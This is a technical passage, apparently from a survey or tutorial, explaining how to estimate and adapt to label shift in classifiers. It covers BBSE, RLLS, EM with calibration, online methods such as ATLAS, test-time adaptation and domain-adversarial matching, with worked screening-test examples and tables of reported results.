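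The problem is much worse with a test that barely separates the classes. A test that flags 50% of ill patients and 45% of healthy ones has an invertible confusion matrix, but the formula now divides by 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05 instead of 0.85. An alarm rate of 47% gives an estimated prevalence of 40%, and an alarm rate of 43% gives −40%. With 1,000 target patients, the standard error at 1% prevalence is 31 percentage points. The clinic would need about 1,300 times as many patients to reach the precision of the good test.

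Lipton and colleagues guard against this by making no correction when σ falls below a chosen limit. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, propose a more gradual remedy, known as RLLS. They estimate θ = w − 1, the distance of each weight from the value it has when nothing has changed, by minimising

‖Cθ − b‖ + Δ‖θ‖

where b is the change in the share of each prediction between the source and target domains. The first term measures how badly the weights fit the predictions. The second is a penalty on large shifts, and its strength Δ is an upper limit on the likely error in the confusion matrix.

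Suppose Δ is 0.03, roughly the error to expect in a matrix based on 1,000 source patients. For the good test, the penalty leaves the estimate at 1%. For the weak test with an alarm rate of 47%, it lowers the estimate from 40% to 10.0%, the prevalence in the source domain. This is still far from the true 1%, but a team that uses it will leave the model's probabilities unchanged instead of making them much less accurate.

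RLLS can also shrink the weights further towards 1 by using 1 + λθ, with λ between 0 and 1. The error bound for θ, like the one for BBSE, contains the factor 1/σ, so regularisation does not make a weak model informative. But the RLLS bound holds without a minimum sample size and is smaller than the BBSE bound by a factor that grows with the number of classes. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues report that on handwritten digits and small photographs, when target inputs were few, an intermediate λ raised accuracy by at least 10% compared with using the full weights (λ = 1) or no weights (λ = 0).

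### Maximising the likelihood

Saerens and colleagues took a different route in 2002. They looked for the label distribution that makes the target inputs as probable as possible. The probability of an input x in the target domain is Σ_y p(x|y) q(y). Modelling p(x|y) directly would be hard for images, but Bayes' rule replaces it with p(y|x) p(x)/p(y), and p(x) does not depend on q(y). It is therefore enough to maximise

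Σᵢ log Σ_y p(y|xᵢ) q(y) / p(y)

over all target inputs xᵢ. The only ingredients are the model's probabilities and the source class shares.

Saerens and colleagues maximise this function with expectation-maximisation (EM). They start from the source distribution, q(y) = p(y), and then alternate between two steps.

1. Apply prior correction to the model's probabilities for every target input, using the current guess of q(y).
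2. Average the corrected probabilities over all target inputs. The average for each class is the new guess of q(y).

The procedure stops when the guess no longer changes. If the guess and the model's probabilities are both correct, the averages match the guess, apart from sampling noise.

In the screening example, the model gives a 66.7% probability of illness after an alarm and 1.16% otherwise. EM starts from a prevalence of 10%, at which these probabilities need no correction. Their average over the target patients is

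0.0585 × 0.667 + 0.9415 × 0.0116 = 5.0%

Prior correction for a prevalence of 5.0% lowers the two probabilities to 48.6% and 0.55%, and their average over the unlabelled inputs is now 3.4%. The estimate falls to 2.6% at the third step and 1.3% at the tenth, and it converges to 1%.

Alexandari and colleagues prove that the function is concave, so it has no lower peaks where the search could get stuck. Other standard optimisation methods therefore also find the maximum. EM's estimates cannot be negative because they are averages of probabilities. If only 4.5% of patients triggered an alarm, inverting the matrix would give a prevalence of −0.6%, whereas EM would approach zero.

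### Why EM needs calibrated probabilities

BBSE uses only the predicted classes, so the model's overconfidence does not affect it. EM uses the predicted probabilities, so overconfidence can distort its estimate. Suppose the screening model gives a 90% probability of illness after an alarm, when the correct probability is 66.7%. EM then gives each alarm too much weight and estimates a prevalence of 5.4% instead of 1%.

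Temperature scaling cannot fix this model, because dividing all logits by one number would also change the correct probability after a negative test. Bias-corrected temperature scaling, the method of Alexandari and colleagues, also adds constants to the logits. With two classes, this gives two numbers to adjust, which is enough to restore both probabilities exactly and bring the estimate back to 1%. With many classes, the constants mainly correct a tendency to predict some classes too often. Vector scaling also gives each class its own multiplier.

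The choice of p(y) in the formula also matters. Alexandari and colleagues show that, even with plenty of data, EM will estimate a shift where none has occurred unless p(y) is the model's average prediction on source data. For the overconfident screening model, that average is 13.2%, although only 10% of source patients are ill. Using 13.2% instead of 10% reduces the error caused by poor calibration, lowering the estimated class weight for illness from 0.54 to 0.36, but the correct weight is 0.1.

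### How the two approaches are related

Garg, Wu and colleagues showed in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) that BBSE and maximum likelihood are variants of one procedure. Let z be any quantity computed from an input in the same way in both domains. Under label shift, p(z|y) is the same in both, by the argument given above for predictions. The procedure can therefore reweight the classes in the source data until the distribution of z matches that in the target data.

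Methods of this kind differ in which z they use and how they match the distributions. BBSE uses the predicted class as z and matches the distributions by solving linear equations. Maximum likelihood uses the full list of calibrated probabilities as z and minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

Garg and colleagues use this framework to prove that, given unlimited data, maximum likelihood finds the right weights if the model is calibrated and its soft confusion matrix is invertible. BBSE also requires that matrix to be invertible. Calibration here means that, among all inputs that receive the same list of probabilities, the true class shares equal that list. This is stricter than requiring the probabilities for each class to be calibrated separately. A model that ignores most of the evidence can still be calibrated, because it need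 not give the correct probability for each individual input.

To find out why maximum likelihood usually outperforms BBSE, Garg and colleagues replaced the model's probabilities for each input with the proportions of true classes among all source examples with the same predicted class. These proportions are calibrated but contain no more information than the confusion matrix. With them, maximum likelihood did about as well as BBSE on simulated data, handwritten digits and small photographs. Its usual advantage therefore comes from the model's finer probabilities and has little to do with how it matches distributions.

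The screening test has only two results, so using only the predicted class loses no information, and both methods give 1%. Suppose instead that the test distinguishes strong from weak alarms, and that half of the alarms for ill patients are strong but only a tenth of the false alarms are. Under the source distribution, a weak alarm still has a 53% chance of coming from an ill patient, so the classifier predicts "ill" for both kinds of alarm and BBSE treats them alike. In large samples, BBSE would need about 1.9 times as many target patients as maximum likelihood for the same precision.

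Garg and colleagues also split the error of maximum likelihood into two parts. One comes from having only m target inputs and falls in proportion to 1/√m. The other is proportional to the model's calibration error, and reducing it takes more labelled source data or a better calibration method, not more target inputs.

### Comparative experiments

Researchers usually test these methods on artificial label shift. They resample a labelled image dataset to match class proportions drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution, with a parameter that controls how uneven the proportions are. In one example with ten classes, a parameter of 0.1 gave one class 44% of the images and three classes almost none, while a parameter of 10 gave every class between 6% and 13%. The researchers then compare the estimated class weights with the true ones.

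Alexandari and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of the established methods, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and photographs of retinas that doctors had graded for diabetic eye disease. For each CIFAR setting, they trained ten models and drew ten random shifts per model. The table shows the median squared error in the class weights. The CIFAR-10 results use 8,000 labelled and 8,000 target images, the CIFAR-100 results use 10,000 of each, and the retina results use 1,500 labelled images. "Extreme" means a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and "mild" means 10. In the retina column, the shift raises the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 90%.

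| Method | CIFAR-10, extreme | CIFAR-10, mild | CIFAR-100, extreme | CIFAR-100, mild | Retinas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBSE, predicted classes | 0.00125 | 0.00055 | 0.587 | 0.206 | 0.049 |
| RLLS, uncalibrated probabilities | 0.00090 | 0.00047 | 0.288 | 0.101 | 0.024 |
| RLLS, bias-corrected | 0.00093 | 0.00048 | 0.236 | 0.073 | 0.022 |
| EM, uncalibrated | 0.00795 | 0.00060 | 1.716 | 0.363 | 0.057 |
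| EM, temperature scaling | 0.00693 | 0.00058 | 0.305 | 0.139 | 0.053 |
| EM, bias-corrected | 0.00022 | 0.00047 | 0.116 | 0.088 | 0.010 |

Without calibration, EM has the largest error in all five columns. Bias correction reduces EM's error 36-fold for the extreme shift on CIFAR-10, where temperature scaling alone hardly helps. RLLS does not rely on calibration and, as expected, gains much less from it.

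Calibrated EM clearly outperforms the other methods when the shift is extreme. When it is mild, the methods perform about equally well on CIFAR-10, and RLLS is slightly better on CIFAR-100. As the samples for the mild CIFAR-100 shift grew from 7,000 to 10,000 images, the error of bias-corrected EM fell only from 0.092 to 0.088, while that of RLLS fell from 0.109 to 0.073. This fits the analysis by Garg and colleagues, since any remaining calibration error would limit EM but not RLLS. With 100 classes, 10,000 labelled images leave only about 100 per class for calibration.

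When the share of healthy eyes in the retina data fell from 73% to 50%, uncalibrated EM did better than it usually does. Its error was 0.197, compared with 0.411 for uncalibrated RLLS, and bias correction lowered EM's error only to 0.195. A team therefore cannot assume that calibration will help equally with every shift, even for the same model. Better calibration still improved the final predictions, since prior correction with the EM estimates raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points without calibration and by 4.6 with bias correction.

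Garg and colleagues compared the methods again on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with 100 simulated data sets for each setting. Calibrated maximum likelihood had a squared error 2 to 10 times lower than the matrix methods, and its advantage was largest under extreme shift. In all these experiments, the images of each class came from the same collection before and after the shift, so the label shift assumption held by design. The results show how well the methods estimate weights when that assumption holds, which it may not in a real deployment.

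### Newer methods

Later work has tried to match the precision of calibrated EM without a separate calibration step. *ELSA* (Tian, Zhang and Zhao, 2023) starts from the soft version of BBSE, which chooses the class weights so that the model's average probabilities on the reweighted source data equal those on the target data. *ELSA* also matches averages, but it gives less influence to inputs that probably belong to a class with a large weight, because these add the most noise. Since this requires the weights being estimated, the method starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the weights settle.

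With 5,000 images from each domain and a moderate shift (a Dirichlet parameter of 1), ELSA's squared error on handwritten digits was 0.00088, compared with 0.00157 for RLLS. ELSA was about as accurate as EM with the best calibration method, so its main advantage over EM is convenience. On a laptop, ELSA took less than 2.5 seconds for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with about 10 seconds for EM with bias-corrected temperature scaling and more than 20 with vector scaling. Tian and colleagues also prove that ELSA's estimates are approximately normally distributed in large samples, which makes it possible to attach a margin of error to them.

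In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) report that their method, LEIP, has lower errors than calibrated EM. LEIP first counts the predicted classes of the target inputs about which the model is most confident. It then goes through the remaining inputs in order of decreasing confidence. For each one, it applies prior correction with the class shares counted so far, takes the most probable class and adds it to the count. Finally, it corrects all the predictions with the resulting shares and counts the classes again.

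The test used 50 random shifts for each setting. With bias-corrected temperature scaling and 2,500 labelled images from CIFAR-10, LEIP lowered the average squared error from 0.00316 to 0.00207 under extreme shift and from 0.00115 to 0.00033 under mild shift. With vector scaling under extreme shift, the difference was smaller (0.00089 against 0.00078). On handwritten digits with temperature scaling alone, LEIP did worse than EM. Without calibration, RLLS did better than both LEIP and EM on CIFAR-10 under extreme shift.

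LEIP counts each input as its most probable class, whereas EM adds up the class probabilities, so LEIP can miss a class that is seldom the most probable. Zhang and colleagues assume that the classifier is relatively accurate, gives probabilities close to the true ones and is highly confident about most inputs. The screening model meets these conditions, but LEIP would still fail on it. At 1% prevalence, the corrected probability of illness after an alarm is 15.4%, so "healthy" is the most probable class for every patient and LEIP would estimate a prevalence of zero. EM gives the correct 1% because it adds up the 15.4% chances. The gains on the two image collections may therefore not carry over to tasks with a rare class of this kind. Zhang and colleagues also do not prove that the estimate converges to the true distribution.

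Findings differ on how best to compute p(y). Alexandari and colleagues found that when they computed it from label counts instead of average predictions, EM without bias correction did poorly and sometimes did harm. Zhang and colleagues found that dividing by label counts gave better weights for both EM and LEIP, and that both methods then beat RLLS when the models were uncalibrated or weakly calibrated. The two groups used different models and resampled the images differently. A team can compare both ways of computing p(y) on its own labelled source data by resampling it to create shifts of known size.

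### How many target inputs are enough

Maity, Sun and Banerjee (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Approaches to the Label Shift Problem*, ask how quickly any method could possibly learn to classify target inputs under label shift. They consider two classes, neither of them extremely rare, and measure the excess risk. This is how much more often a classifier errs than the best possible one. With n labelled source examples and m unlabelled target inputs, the excess risk of the best method in the worst case shrinks in proportion to

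max( n^(−2s/(2s+d)), 1/m )^((1+b)/2)

Here d is the number of input features, s describes how smoothly p(x|y) varies with x, and b is larger when fewer inputs lie close to the boundary between the classes.

The first term reflects how hard it is to learn what each class looks like, and the second how hard it is to estimate a single number, the new prevalence. With four features and s = 1, a million source examples make the first term 0.01. The second term reaches the same value with only 100 target inputs, so collecting many more would hardly improve the classifier. These rates omit constants, so the real number could be several times higher or lower, but they suggest that a modest number of unlabelled inputs is often enough, as long as the model separates the classes well.

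If the target inputs have labels, n + m replaces n in the first term, because labelled target examples also help show what each class looks like. Adding a hundred labelled target examples to a million source examples would barely change that term. This holds only under label shift, where source examples are as informative as target examples about what each class looks like.

Maity and colleagues prove that a classifier that matches distributions, as BBSE does, achieves the best possible rate with unlabelled target data, so maximum likelihood can improve on it only by a constant factor in this setting. The 2-fold to 10-fold reductions in squared error that Garg and colleagues measured are consistent with this result, and in a small clinic such a factor can matter more than the rate.

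### Continuous outputs

When the output is a number, such as a patient's age, there are infinitely many possible values, and the confusion matrix becomes an integral equation:

q(ŷ) = ∫ p(ŷ|y) q(y) dy

This equation may have a unique solution and still be very unstable to solve. Suppose a model estimates age from X-rays, and its estimates are normally distributed around the true age with a standard deviation of 5 years. This scatter blurs the age distribution, so a pattern of peaks ten years apart shrinks to 0.7% of its height in the distribution of estimates. Recovering it would require magnifying that part of the data, including its random noise, about 140 times. A pattern with peaks five years apart would be practically invisible.

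The usual remedy is again to restrict the solution. A team can penalise age distributions that are not smooth, or assume that only the mean and spread have changed, which leaves two numbers to estimate. It can also divide ages into broad bands and use BBSE, but p(x|y) may then change within a band. If the patients in the band from 60 to 80 are now mostly close to 80, their X-rays will look different on average, even though X-rays of patients at any given age look the same as before.

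## Label distributions that keep changing

The estimation methods in the previous section assume that all target inputs come from a single new label distribution. That assumption fails in a clinic that treats flu all year, because prevalence rises every winter and jumps during outbreaks. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that tells flu from hay fever. Each disease causes the same symptoms all year, but the season determines which disease is more common.

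In online label shift, the label distribution qₜ(y) can change at each step t, while p(x|y) stays the same. At each step, the model receives one input or a small batch and must predict immediately. It never receives the correct labels, but it can be updated before the next step using all the inputs so far.

### Regret

Researchers judge online methods by their regret, the excess loss over a chosen comparison strategy. Wu and colleagues compare a method with the best fixed classifier, the one that somebody who knew the whole sequence in advance would pick if they had to use it at every step:

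regret = (1/T) Σₜ ℓₜ(fₜ) − min_f (1/T) Σₜ ℓₜ(f)

Here T is the number of steps, fₜ is the classifier used at step t, and ℓₜ(f) is the error rate of classifier f under qₜ. This quantity is the static regret. Dynamic regret is stricter because it compares the method with the best classifier for each step. If flu prevalence alternates between 2% and 30%, the best fixed classifier is a compromise that suits neither period, and a method can match it without following the changes.

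### Estimating the loss without labels

Under label shift, a team can estimate its current error rate without seeing any labels. The error rate of a classifier f is

ℓₜ(f) = Σ_y e_f(y) qₜ(y)

where e_f(y) is the share of class y that f gets wrong, which the team can measure on held-out source data. Only qₜ(y) is unknown, and inverting the confusion matrix, as BBSE does, gives an estimate of it even from a single input. For the screening test, which flags 90% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones, one alarm gives an estimated prevalence of (1 − 0.05)/0.85 = 112%, and one negative result gives −5.9%. Neither value is possible, but the estimates are right on average. At 1% prevalence, their mean is exactly 1%.

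Wu and colleagues choose among prior-corrected versions of the original classifier, which differ only in the class shares they assume. After each input, their online gradient descent method estimates how small changes in the assumed shares would affect the loss, then moves the shares slightly in the direction that lowers it. Error rates measured on a finite data set change in jumps, so their slope is zero almost everywhere. The researchers therefore also use a smooth substitute, one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. Their other method, Follow The History, averages all past single-input estimates of the class shares and uses the result as the assumed shares.

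The static regret of both methods provably shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T. For gradient descent, the proof requires the loss to be a convex function of the assumed shares. For Follow The History, the true shares must also be the best ones to assume, which is approximately true for an accurate and well-calibrated classifier.

### How far back to look

An average over the whole history responds more slowly as the history grows. A team can instead average only the last w estimates, but it must choose w. Suppose the clinic tests 100 patients a day, and prevalence, now 10%, has been rising by 0.1 percentage points a day. The table gives the errors in the estimated prevalence, in percentage points.

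| Window | Random error | Lag behind the true value | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients (1 day) | 4.0 | under 0.1 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 patients (10 days) | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 5,000 patients (50 days) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

A short window contains too few patients for a reliable estimate, but lengthening it brings in more patients from when the disease was rarer. The best window here is about 1,500 patients, with a typical error of 1.3 points. If prevalence rose ten times as fast, the best window would shrink to about 300 patients and the error would grow to 2.7 points. The clinic therefore needs to know how fast prevalence is changing to choose a window, but that rate is as hard to observe as prevalence itself.

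Wu and colleagues tested several windows on a simulated stream of 100,000 CIFAR-10 images with two label distributions. In the first, dogs made up 55% of the images and each of the other nine classes 5%; in the second, cats and dogs swapped shares. The stream either moved gradually from one distribution to the other or switched between them at fixed intervals. They also tested the windows on a natural stream of 58,437 computer science preprints in order of submission, which a classifier sorted into 23 fields. The table shows error rates in per cent.

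| Method | Gradual change | Switch every 1,000 steps | Switch every 10,000 steps | Preprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 11.63 | 11.62 | 11.63 | 27.21 |
| Best fixed classifier | 10.24 | 10.24 | 10.24 | 25.56 |
| Follow The History | 10.36 | 10.25 | 10.33 | 25.62 |
| Window of 100 | 10.19 | 8.85 | 8.46 | 30.14 |
| Window of 1,000 | 9.52 | 11.16 | 7.84 | 26.09 |
| Window of 10,000 | 9.53 | 10.26 | 10.83 | 25.87 |
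| Gradient descent, smooth loss | 9.75 | 10.21 | 10.05 | 25.70 |

The window of 1,000 steps gave the lowest error when the distribution switched every 10,000 steps, but it hardly helped when the distribution switched every 1,000. Just after a switch, the window contains only images from the old phase, and by the time new images have replaced them, the next switch is due. Seasonal diseases could cause the same problem for a clinic whose window was as long as a season.

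On the preprints, a window of 100 papers did worse than no adaptation, probably because it held only about four papers per field. The other methods lowered the error by 1.1 to 1.7 points, but none clearly beat the best fixed classifier, so tracking the changes in this natural stream gained almost nothing over a single well-chosen correction. Wu and colleagues recommend gradient descent because it never did much worse than the best fixed classifier and sometimes did better.

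### Guarantees for drifting distributions

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, object that static regret is too lenient a standard when the distribution keeps moving. They also doubt that the convexity assumption behind the earlier proof for gradient descent holds in practice. Their own method updates the parameters of the classifier instead of its assumed class shares, using a loss whose expected value is convex. They prove a bound on dynamic regret that depends on the total amount of change,

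V = Σₜ Σ_y |qₜ(y) − qₜ₋₁(y)|

The total dynamic regret over T steps is at most proportional to V^(1/3) T^(2/3), except when the distribution hardly moves. The average regret per step is then at most proportional to the cube root of V/T, where V/T is the average change from one step to the next. The clinic example scales the same way, since a tenfold increase in speed roughly doubled the smallest achievable error, and the cube root of ten is 2.15.

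Plain gradient descent reaches this bound only if the team sets the step size according to V, which the team does not know. Small steps average over a long history and large steps respond quickly, so choosing a step size involves the same trade-off as choosing a window length. ATLAS, the method of Bai and colleagues, runs several copies of the classifier with different step sizes and gives more weight to those with a lower estimated loss so far. It needs only nine copies for 10,000 steps.

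On a CIFAR-10 stream with abrupt changes, the error was 20.8% without adaptation, 17.1% with Follow The History and 15.0% with ATLAS. When the distribution changed slowly, ATLAS had an error of 15.8%, and gradient descent with a single small step size had 15.5%. A version of ATLAS can use a guess about the pattern of change, such as its period. On synthetic data with periodic switches, a guess based on the period lowered the error from 4.3% to 3.4%, but a guess based only on recent data raised it to 4.7%.

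In *Online Label Shift*, Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023) obtain the same cube-root law without requiring a convex loss. They keep the classifier fixed and estimate qₜ separately, treating it as a changing quantity measured with noise. Their method combines running averages that started at different times, so it uses long averages while the distribution is stable and short ones after a change. Prior correction then uses the estimate to adjust the outputs of the classifier, which can be any model that outputs probabilities, including a random forest. They also prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can achieve a better rate in the worst case.

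In Baby and colleagues' experiments, Follow The History mostly beat ATLAS, even under abrupt change. On CIFAR-10, the error was 16% without adaptation, 13% with ATLAS, 11% with Follow The History and 10% with the new method. The ranking of the two older methods was probably reversed because the researchers set aside less labelled data, which ATLAS needs to retrain the classifier. The older methods all improved when given more. The streams were also shorter, at 1,000 steps instead of 10,000. When the class shares rose and fell smoothly, the new method was no better than Follow The History on CIFAR-10, so its added complexity seems to help mainly when changes are abrupt. Prior correction using the true label distribution at every step would have cut the error under abrupt change to 5.4%, so the new method still missed much of the possible gain.

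*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, November 2025) reduces the computation needed for each update by adapting expectation-maximisation to process each input once and then discard it. The method treats its current estimate as if it were based on a number of earlier cases, set by a constant c, and adds each new input's corrected class probabilities to them. A new input barely changes the estimate when c is large, while a small c makes the method respond faster but less accurately, because the method relies on an approximation that holds only for large c.

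Hu and Barria trained a classifier on a version of CIFAR-100 whose rarest class had about a tenth as many images as the most common one. They tested it on a stream where that ratio was about one to fifty and the classes were in a different order. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated and true distributions was 0.108 for the online method and 0.190 for ordinary maximum likelihood. Classification accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.1% for the online method and 63.4% for maximum likelihood. Each test stream had one fixed distribution, so the results show how well the method learns a new distribution, but not how well it follows one that keeps changing.

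### Test-time adaptation with skewed batches

Many systems use test-time adaptation, which updates a network on each batch of unlabelled test inputs, usually to cope with a change in their appearance caused by something like fog or a new camera. Two of its common techniques can fail when the mix of classes also changes.

Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal features using a mean and a variance learned in training. Some methods replace these with the mean and variance of the current test batch, which cancels out an overall change such as lower contrast. But if a batch contains mostly one class, its mean also reflects that class. Suppose a feature equals 1 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones. If one batch contains only ill patients and another only healthy ones, subtracting each batch's mean makes the feature 0 for every patient, and the network can no longer distinguish the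 two groups.

The second technique, entropy minimisation, makes the network's predictions more confident by updating the network to lower their entropy, −Σ_y p(y|x) log p(y|x), which is high when the probability is spread evenly over the classes. However, the network can also reach the lowest possible entropy by giving every input the same label with full confidence. If its predictions are already biased towards some classes, the updates can strengthen that bias, and there are no labels to show the error.

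Park, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts*, measured how much label shift reduces accuracy. They trained a network on a version of CIFAR-10 whose most common class had 100 times as many images as its rarest, using a loss that compensates for the imbalance. They tested it on noisy, blurred and otherwise corrupted images in batches of 64. The table gives accuracies in per cent. "Similar" means that the test classes follow the same order of frequency as in training, and "reversed" means that they follow the opposite order. In both cases, the most common test class has 50 times as many images as the rarest.

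| Method | Similar | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.8 | 44.7 | 33.9 |
| Batch statistics | 78.6 | 53.2 | 25.2 |
| Entropy minimisation (TENT) | 80.4 | 43.7 | 20.3 |
| TENT with label shift adapter | 80.4 | 53.9 | 30.3 |
| IABN | 76.2 | 62.2 | 49.7 |
| IABN with label shift adapter | 80.6 | 63.3 | 71.6 |

TENT, a widely used method that combines both techniques, raised accuracy by almost 24 points when the class mix resembled that of the training data and lowered it by almost 14 when the mix was reversed. If class sizes fell off exponentially, as they usually do in such tests, the most common class made up only about 36% of the reversed test set. These experiments do not cover the far more skewed batches that a camera could produce by filming the same scene for a minute.

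IABN is a normalisation layer designed for streams in which similar inputs follow one another. It keeps the training statistics and corrects them only for individual images that deviate strongly, so the mix of classes in the batch has less influence. In the reversed setting it was almost 30 points better than TENT.

Park and colleagues' remedy is the label shift adapter, a small additional network that takes an estimate of the current label distribution and computes changes to the output layer and a rescaling of the representation. Before deployment, they freeze the main network and train the adapter on source data for the original class mix, a balanced mix and a reversed mix. During deployment, the estimate is a running average of the model's predictions. The adapter adds about 1% to the number of parameters and about 0.02% to the computation per image.

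With TENT, the adapter recovered 10 points in the reversed setting, but the result was still below no adaptation. With IABN, it added 22 points. Using logit adjustment for the estimated distribution in place of the adapter, together with IABN and entropy minimisation, gave only 39.7%. This may be because the corruptions alter p(x|y), so the conditions for exact prior correction no longer hold.

The reversed setting also suits the adapter particularly well. Park and colleagues found that training was more stable when they condensed the label distribution into a single number for how far the mix leans towards classes that were common or rare in training. A mix dominated by classes of medium frequency can therefore get a similar number to a balanced mix. On DomainNet, a collection of photographs, drawings and paintings whose class mixes differ without any resampling, the adapter raised TENT's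 average accuracy only from 70.3% to 71.6%. TENT alone was already 6 points better than no adaptation there, so not every label shift makes it collapse as it did in the reversed setting.

### Training for the worst label distribution

A team can also decide not to adapt at all and train one model that tolerates a range of label distributions. This avoids the risk of bad updates and requires no target data. In their work on distributionally robust optimisation, Zhang and colleagues choose the model parameters θ that minimise

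max over π of Σ_y π(y) L_y(θ), for all π within distance r of the training distribution

where L_y(θ) is the average loss on class y, π is a candidate label distribution, and the distance is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the screening test, r = 0.1 would allow prevalence to rise from 10% to just over a quarter. Training alternates between two updates. One moves weight in π towards the classes with the highest loss, and the other improves the model on examples weighted by π.

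This protection can make the screening test less accurate. Suppose its developers can choose a stricter alarm level that catches only 70% of ill patients but clears 98% of healthy ones. At 10% prevalence, the strict level misclassifies 4.8% of patients and the original level 5.5%, so ordinary training for accuracy would select the strict one. If prevalence rises to 25%, the strict level misclassifies 9.0% and the original 6.3%, so robust training would select the original. If prevalence stays at 10%, using the original level raises the error rate by 0.7 percentage points. If prevalence falls to 1%, the increase is 2.8 points, because the original level misclassifies 5.1% of patients and the strict one 2.3%.

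On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues let an adversary choose the label distribution with the highest error within a given distance. Robust training lowered this worst-case error by up to about 8 points on the training images but only about 2.5 on new images. It worked best with r = 0.1 and became unstable at larger values. The model also learned the easy classes more slowly at first. When the researchers trained with a fixed distribution concentrated on the hardest classes, accuracy on the easy ones fell significantly. For a team that can collect unlabelled inputs, the 2.5-point gain is modest compared with the gains from adaptation in the CIFAR-10 streams, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Robust training is most useful where a model must work from the first input or where nobody can monitor its updates.

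## When classes look different or new classes appear

All the methods so far assume that each class looks the same in the source and target domains, which is seldom exactly true. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLSbench* that the share of positive cases changed during the COVID-19 epidemic, but so did treatment, the ages of the infected and the virus itself.

Such changes can bias the estimators of q(y). Suppose a new variant causes milder symptoms, so that the screening test flags only 70% of ill patients instead of 90%. If 10% of patients are ill, the test flags 11.5% of all patients. BBSE, which still uses the old sensitivity, estimates a prevalence of 7.6%. If p(x|y) could change in any way, source data would be no help in the target domain, so every method below assumes some limit on the change.

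### Matching the representations

The standard remedy for inputs that look different is to train a representation whose distribution is the same in both domains. A well-known method, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), adds a third part to the model, a discriminator that learns to predict from Φ(x) whether an input comes from the source or the target. Training adjusts the representation so that the discriminator fails while the output layer classifies the labelled source examples correctly. If the discriminator does no better than chance, the output layer receives the same mix of vectors in both domains. The hope is that it will then work equally well in both.

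If the class shares differ, a model whose representations match across the two domains cannot be perfect in both. Suppose half of the source examples are positive, but 90% of the target examples are. A model that is perfect on the source predicts "positive" for half of the source inputs. If the representations match, it also predicts "positive" for half of the target inputs, so it must be wrong on at least 40% of them. More generally, let s be the share of positive predictions, which is the same in both domains. The source error is at least |s − p(positive)| and the target error is at least |s − q(positive)|, so their sum is at least |p(positive) − q(positive)|.

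Representations seldom match perfectly in practice. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound that also covers partial matching:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ [d(p(y), q(y)) − d(p(Φ), q(Φ))]²

Here ε_S and ε_T are the source and target errors, and p(Φ) and q(Φ) are the distributions of the representation. The distance d is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of two distributions' Kullback–Leibler divergences from their midpoint. This divergence lies between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes two classes, labels that the input fully determines, and one output layer for both domains. It also assumes that the label distributions are at least as far apart as the representation distributions. The bound still holds when each domain has its own representation network.

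The bound grows as the representations get closer, but it is loose. In the example with 50% and 90% positives, it gives a total error of only about 7%, compared with 40% from the direct argument. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extended the bound to any number of classes and to CDAN, a version of DANN whose discriminator also receives the model's predictions.

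Matching can fail even when the class shares are equal. Zhao and colleagues construct an example with one numerical input. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are positive. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are positive. A classifier that calls everything between −0.5 and 1.5 positive makes no errors in either domain. Suppose the representation adds 1 to each source input and subtracts 1 from each target input. Both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they match perfectly, but the positives are in the upper half for the source and in the lower half for the target. At each point, any classifier that uses this representation is right for one domain and wrong for the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%.

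DANN is based on an earlier theorem that allows for this failure. Under this theorem, the target error is at most the sum of the source error, a distance between the domains, a term for limited data, and λ, the lowest total error any single classifier can achieve on both domains. Matching reduces the distance but can increase λ, which rises from 0 to 1 in the example. Measuring λ requires target labels.

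Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on three collections of digit images with different class shares. In all four adaptation tasks, target accuracy rose quickly, peaked within about ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. This fits the bound, but other differences between the collections could also have contributed to the decline.

### Generalized label shift

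The failures above come from matching the overall distribution of the representation. Tachet des Combes and colleagues propose to match it within each class instead. In generalized label shift, as they define it,

p(Φ(x)|y) = q(Φ(x)|y) for every class y

while the inputs themselves may look different. Computer-generated and real photographs of a car, for example, have hardly any pixels in common, but a good representation might turn both into similar vectors. Ordinary label shift is the special case in which Φ(x) is the input itself.

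The condition guarantees that a classifier's error rates within each class are the same in the target as in the source. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the source and target errors then add up to at most twice the highest error rate on any one class in the source. The screening test's highest class error rate is 10%, the share of ill patients it misses, so the limit is 20%. Its actual errors are 5.5% at 10% prevalence and 5.05% at 1%, which add up to 10.55%. The condition alone does not make a representation useful, since one that maps every input to the same vector also satisfies it.

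A team without target labels cannot compare the classes directly, but it can compare the target representations as a whole with the weighted source representations. If generalized label shift holds, the two distributions are the same once each source example is multiplied by its class weight. In the example with 50% positives in the source and 90% in the target, the weights are 1.8 for positives and 0.2 for negatives. The weighted source is then also 90% positive, so the network can match positives with positives.

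The training procedure estimates these weights as it goes along:

1. Start with all weights equal to 1.
2. During each pass through the data, use the weights when training the discriminator and the representation. In the classification loss, give every class equal total weight.
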